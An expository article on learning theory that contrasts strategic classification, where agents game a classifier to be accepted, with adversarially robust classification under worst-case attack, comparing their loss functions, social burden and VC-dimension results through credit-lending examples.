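# One-sided gaming and worst-case attack in learning theory

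## Two models of how people respond to a classifier

A classifier is a rule, usually fitted to past data, that sorts cases into classes. Once it is in use, people can change the inputs it receives. Strategic classification and adversarially robust classification are two branches of learning theory that study this problem under different assumptions about what those people want.

A hypothetical lender approves every applicant with a credit score of 650 or more, and opening or closing cards and accounts can shift anyone's score by up to 30 points in either direction. The lender's rule is a gatekeeper, meaning an automated classifier that grants something when it outputs 1 and refuses it when it outputs 0. An applicant at 630 who wants the loan raises their score to 650 and gets it, while an applicant at 660 already qualifies and has no reason to change theirs. A saboteur who controls the same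 30-point shifts, and whose only aim is to make the lender wrong, will raise a bad borrower from 630 to 650, as the borrower would have done anyway. But the saboteur will also lower a sound borrower from 660 to 640, which no applicant would do to themselves, so that the lender refuses someone who would have repaid.

In gaming, an agent changes its features only to turn a 0 into a 1, while in an attack, an opponent changes them to cause any misclassification, whether a wrongful refusal or a wrongful approval. Many of the differences between the two theories, including how they count errors and how many examples a learner needs, come from how they treat the sound borrower at 660.

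### The game and the reachable set

Each agent has a feature vector x (credit score, income, number of accounts) and a true label y, which is 1 if the agent would repay and 0 if not. A classifier h assigns 0 or 1 to every feature vector. The lender picks h from a hypothesis class H, such as all thresholds on the credit score or all linear rules that combine score and income.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models classification as a game between Jury, who publishes a classifier, and Contestant, who sees it and may then change the features at a cost. Economists call a game in which one player commits and the other responds a Stackelberg game. As Jury, the lender cannot adjust its rule after seeing the responses, so it has to choose the rule that will work best once everybody has responded. This can be easy when the response is gaming. For example, to serve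 exactly those borrowers whose honest score is 650 or more, the lender can publish a threshold of 680, which all of them can reach and nobody else can. No such correction exists against the saboteur, because a higher threshold only changes which sound borrowers are close enough to drag below it.

In the attack model, the opponent also picks the change after the learner has settled on h. Both models therefore usually assume that the agent knows the rule in full. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) identifies this as a key assumption of the gaming literature and instead studies agents who must estimate the rule from samples. Podimata concedes in the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) that people who adapt to a rule seldom know it in full. Hardt and colleagues nevertheless had a practical reason for the assumption. A rule is hard to keep secret because outsiders can often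 infer it from its decisions, and in some applications regulation requires disclosure.

What can an agent reach? Suppose that acceptance is worth r to the agent, that refusal is worth nothing, and that presenting z instead of x costs c(x, z), with no charge for staying at x. An agent whom h already accepts does not move. An agent whom h refuses moves only if some accepted point costs less than r. (Hardt and colleagues use the labels −1 and 1, so that acceptance gains the agent 2 and the limit is 2.) The cost function then matters only through the points that fall under the limit, and these make up the reachable set:

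N[x] = {x} ∪ {z : c(x, z) < r}.

After gaming, an agent at x gets outcome 1 exactly when h gives 1 somewhere in N[x]. This simplification ignores how much the agent spent, so someone who got the loan for almost nothing counts the same as someone who spent nearly the whole value of the loan to get it.

Other work specifies the set of reachable points directly, without using costs. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) uses a manipulation graph, whose nodes are feature vectors and whose arrows lead from each x to the vectors that an agent at x can present. N[x] consists of x and the vectors its arrows lead to. The arrows can run one way. For example, a person can easily close an old account but can't easily recover its long history. For attacks, *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) often uses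 all points within a distance ε of x, which makes reachability symmetric, though its definitions allow any relation between points. The same set N[x] can model either gaming or attack, and the two differ only in which point the agent chooses from it.

*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2021) represents each agent's motive with a variable r, which measures how much the agent values output 1 over output 0 and can be negative. Setting r = 0 for everybody gives ordinary classification, and r = 1 for everybody gives gaming. Setting r = 1 for every agent with true label 0 and r = −1 for every agent with true label 1 gives attack, because every agent then wants to be misclassified. Mixed cases also occur in practice. In the paper's example, people who could work from home and had paid leave tended to want a COVID-19 test, while some low-income workers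 without leave preferred to avoid one.

Both models assume that manipulation does not change the true label y. A new credit card changes a borrower's score but not whether they will repay, and an invisible alteration to a photograph does not change which animal it shows. Neither model covers real improvement, such as a student becoming a better candidate by studying harder, because it changes y along with x.

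The basic versions of both theories also assume that the training data are unmanipulated, because people start changing their features only once the rule is in force. A gatekeeper such as a lender can sometimes make this assumption true. Cohen and colleagues point out that a gatekeeper that accepts everybody for a while will observe unaltered features, since nobody gains by changing them, though this would be an expensive way for a bank to gather data.

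### Learning from examples

The lender does not know in advance who will repay. It has m past cases, each a pair (x, y) drawn independently from the same unknown distribution D, and it wants a rule that rarely errs on new cases from D. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the learned rule must fall short of the required accuracy by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample. The sample complexity is the smallest m that guarantees this for every D.

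In the realisable setting, some hypothesis in H has zero error, and the learner's error must be at most ε. In the agnostic setting, H may have no such hypothesis, and the learner's error must be within ε of the lowest error in H. Whether a problem is realisable depends on the loss, which manipulation changes. Suppose that borrowers with an honest score of 650 or more always repay and the rest never do. A threshold of 650 is perfect with honest features and a threshold of 680 is perfect with gaming, but no threshold is perfect under attack. The same borrowers and the same class H therefore give a realisable problem under gaming and an agnostic one under attack.

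The standard way to learn is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the hypothesis in H that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. ERM fails when H is so rich that it can fit any labelling of the sample, because a good fit is then no evidence that the hypothesis will do well on new data. Learning theorists measure richness by VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of points if it produces every possible labelling of them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters.

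Plot three applicants by score and income, not all on one straight line, and let H consist of the linear rules, each of which accepts everything on one side of a line. Three points have eight labellings. Two of these treat all three applicants alike, and a line drawn well off to one side produces them. In each of the other six, one applicant gets a different answer from the other two, and a line can always cut off one corner of a triangle. So H shatters the three points. (Three points in a row would not do, since no line accepts the outer two and refuses the middle one, but the definition asks only that some set of three should work.)

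For any four points, some combination of acceptances and refusals is impossible with a linear rule. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no linear rule refuses that point and accepts the rest. If the four points form a quadrilateral, no linear rule accepts one pair of opposite corners and refuses the other pair. With two features, the VC dimension is therefore 3, and with d features it is d + 1. Thresholds on the credit score alone have VC dimension 1, because no threshold accepts the lower of two scores and refuses the higher.

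In ordinary learning, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed grows like the dimension divided by ε in the realisable setting and by ε² in the agnostic one. The adversarial VC dimension of Cullina and colleagues and the strategic VC dimension of Sundaram and colleagues are corresponding measures for settings where agents move. Both count labellings after manipulation instead of before.

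A proper learner must output a hypothesis from H, as ERM does, while an improper learner may output any function. For example, an improper learner may output the majority vote of three linear rules, which is usually not a linear rule itself because its boundary has corners. Restricting learners to proper ones does not change which classes are PAC learnable in the ordinary setting, but under attack it can make a learnable class unlearnable. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) constructs a class of VC dimension at most 1 that an improper learner can learn under attack but no proper learner can, however many examples it gets.

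### Where the two models came from

Both lines of research have roots in work on spam. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes a game between a spam filter and an adversary who rewrites messages. Each change has a cost, and the adversary gives up when the total exceeds the value of a delivered message. The adversary can alter only the malicious messages, so if output 1 stands for delivery to the inbox, the manipulation goes in one direction. This is narrower than gaming because honest senders don't change their messages. In gaming, a sound borrower whom the lender would refuse has as much reason to raise their credit score as a bad borrower does.

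Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, let the learner move first and the spam sender respond. They objected to the usual worst-case treatment, in which the adversary's gain is the learner's loss. A fraudster wants profit, which is not the exact opposite of an email provider's goal of catching spam without blocking legitimate mail. They argued that preparing for an adversary who wants to do maximal damage is often too pessimistic.

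Hardt and colleagues applied the Stackelberg order to school admissions. Their opening example is the number of books in a household, which predicts success at school until parents learn that it counts and buy books that nobody reads. They distinguished their work from earlier adversarial work, which they described as zero-sum, because admitting a good student benefits both sides. That description does not fit Dalvi and colleagues well, since their filter and adversary each have their own payoffs and costs. A firmer difference is statistical. Unlike Brückner and Scheffer, Hardt and colleagues defined success on the underlying distribution rather than the sample, so they had to prove that a learned rule carries over to new people. Their own experiment used review spam from a Brazilian social network.

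Research on adversarial examples developed alongside this work. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer, and for every network and image they tried, they found one that was hard to see. In one test on handwritten digits, such changes reduced the network's accuracy to 0%, while random noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified. Searching therefore finds errors that random noise mostly does not produce, which is a good reason to study the worst case. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described such changes as "intentionally worst-case perturbations". Nobody in these experiments stood to gain from one answer over another, and the theory that Cullina and colleagues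 and Montasser and colleagues later built does not model such an incentive.

In *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli complained that newcomers dated the whole subject from the work on deep networks and were rediscovering what spam researchers already knew. Their classification of attackers covers both motives, because it separates attackers who want one specific error from those who will accept any error. Still, the two lines of research have mostly stayed separate. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still uses the Jury and Contestant of strategic classification, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still opens with a picture of a panda, the standard illustration in work on adversarial examples.

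In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vorobeychik thinks researchers separate strategic classification from adversarial machine learning largely out of habit. He argues that nearly all common versions of strategic classification are mathematically identical to adversarial machine learning and differ mainly in the cost functions each community finds convenient. He rejects the objection that strategic agents do not try to maximise error, for two reasons. He argues that maximal error was only ever a proxy for what attackers want, and that adversarial training, which alternates between generating manipulated inputs and refitting the classifier on them, works with any method of generating those inputs.

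Vorobeychik is surely right about the agent's side of the problem. An applicant seeking a loan and a malware author evading a scanner both look for a feasible change that yields the output they want. The gatekeeper's side is less clear. The standard training objective he writes down assumes the worst change for every example, including sound borrowers, so it prepares the lender for a borrower at 660 who tries to be refused. He notes that only people whom the rule would otherwise reject have a reason to change their features. If the objective includes that exception, the lender minimises a different quantity.

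## What each kind of manipulation costs the gatekeeper

A loss function assigns each case a number, here 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and the learner looks for a rule with low average loss over D. Gaming and attack lead to different loss functions even when the applicants, their labels and their reachable sets are the same. Below, a true positive is an agent with true label 1 and a true negative is an agent with true label 0, regardless of how the classifier labels them.

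### Three loss functions

The gaming loss compares the true label with the outcome that the agent ends up with. The induced classifier, written ĥ, gives that outcome as a function of the original features:

ĥ(x) = max of h(z) over all z in N[x].

*Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) equivalently defines the gaming loss as 1 if ĥ(x) ≠ y and 0 otherwise. Cohen and colleagues use the same definition and call it the strategic loss.

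The attack loss is 1 if h(z) ≠ y for at least one z in N[x], and 0 otherwise. Montasser and colleagues call its average over D the robust risk.

In *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification*, Lechner and Urner (2022) proposed a third loss, the manipulation-penalising loss. It is 1 when h(x) ≠ y, or when h refuses x but accepts some other point in N[x]. The second case applies whatever the true label is, so it includes a true positive who gets the right outcome only after changing their features.

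All three become simpler once they are split by label.

| Loss | True negative (y = 0) | True positive (y = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | max of h over N[x] | 1 − max of h over N[x] |
| Manipulation-penalising | max of h over N[x] | 1 − h(x) |
| Attack | max of h over N[x] | 1 − min of h over N[x] |

The losses are equal on true negatives because a bad borrower who wants the loan and a saboteur who wants the lender to be wrong are both looking for an accepted point in N[x]. This requires that there be only two outputs. With three or more, the saboteur may settle for a wrong answer that the borrower doesn't want. On true positives, the gaming loss is 1 only if every reachable point is refused, while the attack loss is 1 if any of them is. The penalising loss depends only on the true positive's starting point.

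The penalising loss lies between gaming and attack in terms of Sundaram and colleagues' preference r. True negatives have r = 1, as they do under gaming and attack, but true positives have r = 0, so they don't care about the outcome and stay where they are. The penalising loss is therefore also the plain error rate when only true negatives manipulate, as in Dalvi and colleagues' spam-filter setting.

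Since x itself belongs to N[x], the minimum of h over N[x] is at most h(x), and h(x) is at most the maximum. Subtracting each from 1 reverses the order, so for every example and every h,

gaming loss ≤ penalising loss ≤ attack loss.

After averaging over D, the gaming loss is still at most the penalising loss, which is at most the attack loss. The same order holds for the lowest errors achievable in a class H. The hypothesis with the lowest penalising loss has a gaming loss that is no higher, so the lowest gaming loss in H is no higher either. The same argument shows that the lowest penalising loss is at most the lowest attack loss. A problem that is realisable under attack is therefore also realisable under the other two losses.

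### A worked example

Suppose honest scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10. People with an honest score of 5 or more repay, and the rest do not. Everyone can move their score by up to 1 point in either direction, and the lender accepts scores of t or more.

If the lender publishes a threshold of 5 without preparing for gaming, everyone between 4 and 5 raises their score to 5 and gets a loan. They are 10% of the population, and none of them repays. If the threshold is 6, they can't reach it, but the true positives between 5 and 6 still can, so the gaming loss drops to zero.

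The other two losses cannot reach zero because of the people near the threshold. An attacker can produce either output for anyone within 1 point of t, so everyone in that band counts as an error whatever their label. The band is 2 points wide and holds 20% of the population. For any t from 4 to 6, the band includes the score of 5 and there are no other errors. For the penalising loss, only the lower half of the band matters, from t − 1 to t, because true negatives there get in and true positives have to move. That half holds 10% of the population, and there are no other errors for any t from 5 to 6.

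| Threshold | Error if nobody manipulates | Gaming loss | Penalising loss | Attack loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 5.5 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 6 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 7 | 20% | 10% | 20% | 30% |

Between 5 and 6, the error without manipulation rises as the gaming loss falls. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) explain why this can happen in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*. Gaming harms the learner only on true negatives, because on true positives it can only turn a wrongful refusal into a correct acceptance.

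*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) describes it as a known result that gaming can only lower the accuracy of a given rule. The threshold of 6 is a counterexample, since it classifies 90% of people correctly when nobody manipulates and all of them correctly when everybody games. The paper also states that the best achievable accuracy is the same with and without gaming, which holds in this example.

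### Why attack needs a gap between the classes

Even a rule more complex than a threshold can't avoid a large loss against an attacker. A true negative at 4 and a true positive at 6 can both be moved to 5. If the rule accepts 5, the attacker moves the true negative there, and if it refuses 5, the attacker moves the true positive there, so every rule gets at least one of the two wrong. The same argument applies to every true negative between 3 and 5, paired with the true positive 2 points higher. These pairs cover 40% of the population, and any rule gets at least half of the people in them wrong, so its attack loss is at least 20%.

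Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, proved a general version of this argument. For two equally common classes, the lowest attack loss of any classifier is

½ (1 − D*),

where D* measures how many opposite-label pairs must lie too far apart to collide. More exactly, match the true negatives with the true positives so that as few pairs as possible are more than twice the reach apart, and D* is the share of pairs that still are. In the example, the true negatives below 3 have no true positive within 2 points. They are 60% of all true negatives, so D* is 0.6 and the formula gives 20% again.

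The lender can bring the attack loss to zero only if no true negative's reachable set overlaps a true positive's. With a reach of 1 point, this requires an empty stretch of 2 points between the classes. Image recognition may well meet this condition. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that the classes in four image datasets are much further apart than the size of the alterations experimenters typically use. It also proved that a distance of 2r between classes is enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust to changes of size r. Pydi and Jog calculated the lowest possible loss for four image datasets and got values above zero. The two results are compatible because the lowest possible loss depends on how far the opponent can move an image. The condition is harder to meet with credit applicants, because many borrowers fall just above and just below any line a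 lender might draw.

The 20% also depends on the label staying with the person. Pydi and Jog discuss another definition of attack loss, which compares h(z) with the true label at z instead of at x. Under that definition the threshold of 5 would be perfect, because a sound borrower dragged down to 4.5 would be labelled unsound and refusing them would be correct. That definition might suit an image altered until it really shows another animal, but it doesn't suit lending, because a saboteur who lowers someone's score hasn't made them less likely to repay.

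The penalising loss also needs a gap, but only half as wide. Suppose there is a true negative at 4.5 and a true positive at 5.5. If the rule accepts 5.5, the true negative moves there and is accepted. If it refuses 5.5, the true positive has to move. Pairing people 1 point apart in this way shows that no rule has a penalising loss below 10%.

For zero loss under gaming, the rule must instead refuse every point that any true negative can reach, and every true positive must be able to reach a point the rule accepts. Here the true negatives can reach everything below 6, and every true positive can reach 6 or more. The two groups don't need a gap between them because the true positives start ahead and can move just as far in the same direction.

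Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025) explain in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* that gaming shifts the boundary of a linear rule by exactly the reach, in any number of dimensions, when the cost is the straight-line distance moved. The lender can shift the boundary back by the same amount, so any two classes that a linear rule can separate with honest features remain separable under gaming.

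This stops working if true positives have true negatives on both sides. For example, a true positive at 5 with a reach of 1 can get to any score from 4 to 6. True negatives at 4.5 and 5.5 with the same reach cover 3.5 to 5.5 and 4.5 to 6.5, so at least one of them can match any score the true positive reaches. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld use arrangements like this to construct populations that some rule classifies perfectly without manipulation, but where no rule under gaming does better than giving everyone the more common label. The lender also needs the scale to extend far enough above the line. If only people with 9.5 or more repaid and 10 were the highest possible score, everyone from 9 up could reach 10, and no threshold would separate those who repay from those just below 9.5 who don't.

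### The cost behind a gaming loss of zero

A fifth of all true positives fall between 5 and 6. With the threshold of 6, they have to manipulate to get a loan that they would have gotten without manipulating if the threshold were 5. The gaming loss doesn't include this burden because it depends only on final outcomes.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, introduced a measure of it that they call social burden:

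burden(h) = E[ min { c(x, z) : h(z) = 1 } | y = 1 ].

The burden is the least cost of reaching an accepted point, averaged over true positives. The average includes those who would give up because the cost exceeds the value of acceptance. In the example, suppose raising a score costs 1 unit per point and acceptance is worth 1 unit. For a threshold t between 5 and 6, the burden is then (t − 5)²/10. It rises from 0 at a threshold of 5 to 0.1 at 6, where a fifth of the true positives must raise their scores, at an average cost of half a unit.

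*Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) splits social burden into two factors: the share of qualified people whom the rule rejects at their original features, and the average cost to those people of changing the decision. Groups with the same rejection rate can differ in average cost, so a lender that initially accepts the same proportion of creditworthy borrowers from each group may still burden one group much more.

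Milli and colleagues proved that the conflict between accuracy and burden is quite general. They assume that moving to features with a higher probability of repayment always has a cost, that larger increases cost more, and that moving down is free. Agents who move therefore go only as far as the accepted point with the lowest probability of repayment, so every classifier has the same effect as some threshold on that probability. Without manipulation, the most accurate threshold is 0.5. Under gaming it is at least as high, because gaming lets in people from below the threshold. Raising the threshold also raises the cost for people below it who would repay. Any rule that is more accurate under gaming than the 0.5 threshold therefore has a higher social burden.

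They argue that a gatekeeper should often choose a threshold between the unprepared one and the most accurate one. One of their examples is an aid organisation that uses a classifier after a natural disaster. The true positives are people in need, who may find it very hard to change their features, but false claims use up resources that others need.

The burden can also be unequal. In a sample of 301,536 credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. When they assumed a fixed cost per point, raising the threshold widened the gap in burden between the two groups. The scores are real but the cost is assumed, so the result shows which group would need to raise its scores more, not the actual cost to borrowers.

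A group can be worse off even with identical scores if the same change costs it more. In the worked example, people whose cost per point is twice as high can raise their scores by only half a point. With a threshold of 6, the true positives among them who score between 5 and 5.5 don't get in, so the gaming loss is no longer zero for this group either.

Lechner and Urner designed their loss to include this burden in the learner's objective. They object that a lender who minimises the gaming loss publishes a rule that does not openly reflect the standard it cares about, and that the burden then appears only as a side effect. They also reject the opposite solution, which Zhang and Conitzer studied, of allowing only rules that give nobody a reason to manipulate. Suppose people's features are whole numbers and everyone can move one step up or down. Any rule that accepts one number and refuses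 the next gives somebody a reason to move, so the lender can only accept everyone or refuse everyone. If the two labels are equally common, either choice is wrong about half the time. The penalising loss discourages manipulation without forbidding it, and some classes of rules that gaming makes unlearnable are learnable under this loss.

A small example of theirs shows how the choice of loss changes the rule. People have scores of 1, 2, 3 or 4 and can raise them by 1 but not lower them, and those at 3 and 4 are the true positives. A threshold of 3.5 has a gaming loss of zero however many people have each score, because the people at 3 can reach 4 and the people at 2 cannot. Under the penalising loss, the choice between 2.5 and 3.5 depends on how many people are at 2 and how many are at 3. A threshold of 2.5 lets in the people at 2, so its loss is the share of the population at 2, while a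 threshold of 3.5 forces the people at 3 to move, so its loss is the share at 3.

If 5% of people are at 2 and 40% are at 3, the penalising loss is lower at a threshold of 2.5 (5%) than at 3.5 (40%). The gaming loss is still lower at 3.5, although that threshold makes 40% of the population manipulate in order to be accepted and keeps out only 5%. With the shares reversed, both losses are lower at 3.5. The attack loss equals the penalising loss here because nobody can lower a score, so a saboteur cannot harm a true positive whom the rule already accepts.

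Lechner and Urner are right that a learner should take those shares into account, but their loss measures burden coarsely. It counts one full error for a true positive who is a tenth of a point short, for one who has to spend nearly the whole value of the loan, and for a loan to somebody who will never repay it. In the example with scores from 0 to 10, the penalising loss is 10% for every threshold from 5 to 6, so it gives the lender no reason to prefer one over another, although the burden rises from 0 to 0.1 over that range.

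Adding the burden to the gaming loss would separate them. With equal weights, the sum is (6 − t)/10 + (t − 5)²/10, which is lowest at a threshold of 5.5. There the lender wrongly accepts 5% of the population, and the burden is 0.025. But the lender would have to know each applicant's costs and decide how much they matter compared with its own errors. For the penalising loss, it needs to know only which points each applicant can reach.

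## How manipulation changes shattering

Manipulation changes what a class of rules can shatter, so it affects how many examples the lender needs as well as how low its error can get. Once people change their features, we can count either the final outcomes that the rules in H produce or the errors they make. Both counts give the same dimension under gaming. Under attack, the final outcome depends on a person's true label as well as their features, so we count errors.

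### Patterns of outcomes and patterns of errors

The induced class Ĥ contains the induced classifier ĥ of every rule h in H. It shatters n points if, for each of the 2ⁿ patterns of 0s and 1s, some rule in H produces that pattern of outcomes after the agents have gamed the rule.

Counting gaming errors instead of outcomes doesn't change which sets can be shattered. Suppose two applicants have true labels 1 and 0. A rule that ends up accepting both makes an error only on the second, and one that refuses both makes an error only on the first. Accepting only the first gives no errors, and accepting only the second gives two. Each pattern of outcomes matches exactly one pattern of errors, so if all four patterns of outcomes are possible, all four patterns of errors are too. Shattering under gaming is therefore ordinary shattering with Ĥ in place of H.

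Montasser and colleagues point out that learning under attack does not, in general, reduce to ordinary learning with a modified class. Two people with the same features but different labels can get different outcomes, so the attack-loss class contains, for each h in H, the function that maps a labelled point (x, y) to the attack loss of h on that point. This class shatters (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) if the rules in H produce every pattern of errors under attack on these points while the labels stay fixed.

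Let ȟ(x) be the minimum of h over N[x], which is the outcome for an agent at x who tries to be refused, and let Ȟ be the class of all such functions. The attack loss of h is ĥ(x) on a true negative and 1 − ȟ(x) on a true positive. On true negatives alone, the attack-loss class is therefore exactly the induced class Ĥ. If Ĥ shatters a set of points, the attack-loss class shatters the same points with every label set to 0, so its VC dimension is at least that of Ĥ.

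For an upper limit, take any labelled points that the attack-loss class shatters and separate them by label. Ĥ must shatter the true negatives among them, so there are at most VC(Ĥ) of those. Ȟ must shatter the true positives, since exchanging 0 and 1 throughout doesn't change which sets a class shatters, so there are at most VC(Ȟ) of those. Together,

VC(Ĥ) ≤ VC(attack-loss class) ≤ VC(Ĥ) + VC(Ȟ).

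Thresholds on the credit score are at the lower end of this range. If everyone can move by 30 points, a threshold of t acts like a threshold of t − 30 on people who want to be accepted and t + 30 on people who want to be refused. Ĥ and Ȟ therefore both consist of thresholds and have VC dimension 1, so a shattered set cannot contain two people with the same label. Now take two people with different labels, a true negative at a and a true positive at b. A threshold that gets both wrong must be above b − 30 and at most a + 30, which requires b − a < 60. A threshold that gets both right must be above a + 30 and at most b − 30, which requires b − a > 60. No pair can meet both requirements, so the attack-loss class also has VC dimension 1.

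Manipulation can also make a class simpler. Montasser and colleagues consider the class of all rules on an infinite set of points, with an opponent who can move any point to any other. The class has infinite VC dimension when nobody moves. If the agents are gaming instead, a rule that accepts at least one point accepts everyone, so Ĥ contains only two functions (accept everyone and refuse everyone) and has VC dimension 1. The attack-loss class also has VC dimension 1, because under attack a rule that accepts some points and refuses others is wrong about every point, and each constant rule is wrong only about points with the opposite label.

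### Strategic VC dimension and adversarial VC dimension

Sundaram and colleagues cover both kinds of count with a single definition, which uses their preference r. An agent at x with preference r presents a point z that makes

r · h(z) − c(x, z)

as large as possible. The agent pays up to |r| for the output it prefers, so the outcome is the maximum of h over N[x] if r is positive and the minimum if r is negative. (They count a point that costs exactly |r| as reachable.)

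Let R be the set of preferences that agents may have. For n agents with fixed features and preferences, the rules in H produce some number of distinct patterns of final outcomes. The n-th shattering coefficient is the largest such number over all choices of features and of preferences from R. The strategic VC dimension, SVC(H, R, c), is the largest n for which this coefficient equals 2ⁿ. It is also the ordinary VC dimension of a class of functions on pairs (x, r), which treats the preference r as an additional feature.

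This definition does not use the true labels. If R contains only 0 and every move has a positive cost, SVC is the ordinary VC dimension of H. If R contains a single positive number, SVC is the VC dimension of Ĥ.

Three years earlier, Cullina and colleagues had defined the adversarial VC dimension (AVC) in terms of errors. They replaced each rule h with a corrupted version that gives a third output, wrong for either label, whenever h is not constant on N[x]. The corrupted version makes an error on (x, y) exactly when h has attack loss 1 at (x, y). AVC is the largest n for which the corrupted rules produce all 2ⁿ patterns of errors on some n labelled points, so it is the VC dimension of the attack-loss class.

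Sundaram and colleagues proved that AVC equals SVC when R = {+r, −r} and N[x] contains the points that cost at most r. To see why, suppose that in any set of labelled points, each true negative has the preference +r and each true positive has the preference −r. The error equals the outcome for a true negative, because accepting it is a mistake, and 1 minus the outcome for a true positive. With labels (0, 1, 1), for example, the outcomes (1, 1, 0) become the errors (1, 0, 1), because the second and third entries flip. The labels stay fixed as the rule h varies, so the same entries flip for every rule. The number of distinct error patterns therefore equals the number of distinct outcome patterns.

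The argument also works in reverse, because any choice of preferences from {+r, −r} determines a choice of labels. Both groups look for the choice that allows the most patterns, with Cullina and colleagues choosing labels and Sundaram and colleagues choosing preferences.

A larger set R offers more agents to shatter, so SVC cannot decrease as R grows. Gaming allows one preference and attack allows two, which again gives VC(Ĥ) ≤ AVC. For any R that contains both +r and −r, SVC is at least AVC.

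Sundaram and colleagues also proved that for every n, there is a problem in which SVC is n while both VC and AVC are 1, so the difference can be arbitrarily large. For n = 3, their construction has three applicants, numbered 1 to 3, and eight profiles they can present, one for each subset of {1, 2, 3}. Each rule accepts a single profile. Presenting a profile lowers applicant i's utility by i if the profile contains the number i, and by i + 1 if it doesn't.

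Suppose that applicant 1 values acceptance at 1, applicant 2 at 2 and applicant 3 at 3. Each is then willing to switch to exactly the profiles that contain their own number. The rule that accepts only {1, 3} ends up accepting applicants 1 and 3, and the other seven rules give the other seven patterns. But if all three value acceptance at 2, applicant 1 is willing to switch to any profile and applicant 3 to none, so only applicant 2's outcome depends on the rule. Any other common value also leaves at most one applicant whose outcome can vary. Agents who prefer to be refused add nothing to the shattering, because anyone at the accepted profile can switch to another at a cost of 1.

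All three applicants in the shattered set are ordinary gaming agents who want to be accepted, and they differ only in how far they will move. Gaming has the higher dimension here because AVC is computed with the same limit for everybody. If an attacker could move each applicant as far as that applicant would move on their own, the reachable sets would be the same in both problems, and the attack-loss class would shatter the three applicants too. With equal reachable sets, the dimension for gaming is never higher than the dimension for attack.

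### A code that gaming erases

In the example above, each applicant had a reachable set designed for them. The next example uses only points on a line, and everyone has the same reach. Filmus and colleagues use it to show that a class of VC dimension 1 can have an induced class of any dimension n.

For n = 3, there is one rule f_S for each subset S of {1, 2, 3}. Each subset has a code number x_S, the sum of 0.1 if S contains 1, 0.01 if it contains 2, and 0.001 if it contains 3. The rule f_S accepts the point i + x_S for each i in S and rejects everything else. For example, the subset {1, 3} has the code 0.101, so its rule accepts only 1.101 and 3.101.

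Three applicants stand at 1⅓, 2⅓ and 3⅓, and each can move by up to ⅓ in either direction. The first can present any value from 1 to 1⅔, the second any value from 2 to 2⅔, and the third any value from 3 to 3⅔.

| S | Points that f_S accepts | Outcome at 1⅓ | Outcome at 2⅓ | Outcome at 3⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {2} | 2.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {3} | 3.001 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
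| {1, 2} | 1.11, 2.11 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {1, 3} | 1.101, 3.101 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {2, 3} | 2.011, 3.011 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1.111, 2.111, 3.111 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without manipulation, the class has VC dimension 1. It shatters a single point such as 1.1, which one rule accepts and the others refuse. It cannot shatter two points, because two different rules would have to accept the first point, one accepting the second as well and the other refusing it. Each point appears at most once in the second column, so at most one rule accepts it.

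With gaming, all eight patterns appear in the last three columns, so the induced class shatters the three applicants. Its VC dimension is exactly 3, because shattering four points would require 16 patterns and there are only eight rules.

Without gaming, a single acceptance identifies the rule. If the lender accepts 1.101, the digits after the decimal point show that S is {1, 3}, so the only other accepted point is 3.101. With gaming, the applicant at 1⅓ gets the loan if there is an accepted point anywhere between 1 and 1⅔, whether 1.1, 1.11, 1.101 or 1.111. Their acceptance therefore shows that S contains 1 but not whether it contains 2 or 3. A class is simple if one answer constrains the others, and here that constraint came only from the exact position of the accepted points, which gaming hides.

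The construction gives the same table for every reach from ⅓ to ⅔, because applicants are always within ⅓ of an accepted point meant for them and more than ⅔ away from any other. Rescaling the line gives an example for any other reach.

### The same code with the labels reversed

The idea first appeared in work on worst-case attack. Montasser and colleagues state in Lemma 2 that for every m there is a class of VC dimension at most 1 whose attack-loss class has VC dimension at least m. They choose m points whose reachable sets don't overlap and define one rule for each string of m bits. Wherever the string has a 1, the rule refuses one point in the corresponding reachable set, and it accepts everything else. No two rules refuse the same point, which has the same effect as the decimal code.

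The table also works for this lemma if every rule in it is reversed. The reversed rule for {1, 3} refuses 1.101 and 3.101 and accepts all other points. Suppose the three applicants are now true positives. All eight rules accept them at their original positions, but under the reversed rule for {1, 3} an attacker can move the applicants at 1⅓ and 3⅓ to the two refused points, so the errors are (1, 0, 1). The other seven rules give the other seven error patterns, so the attack-loss class shatters the three true positives.

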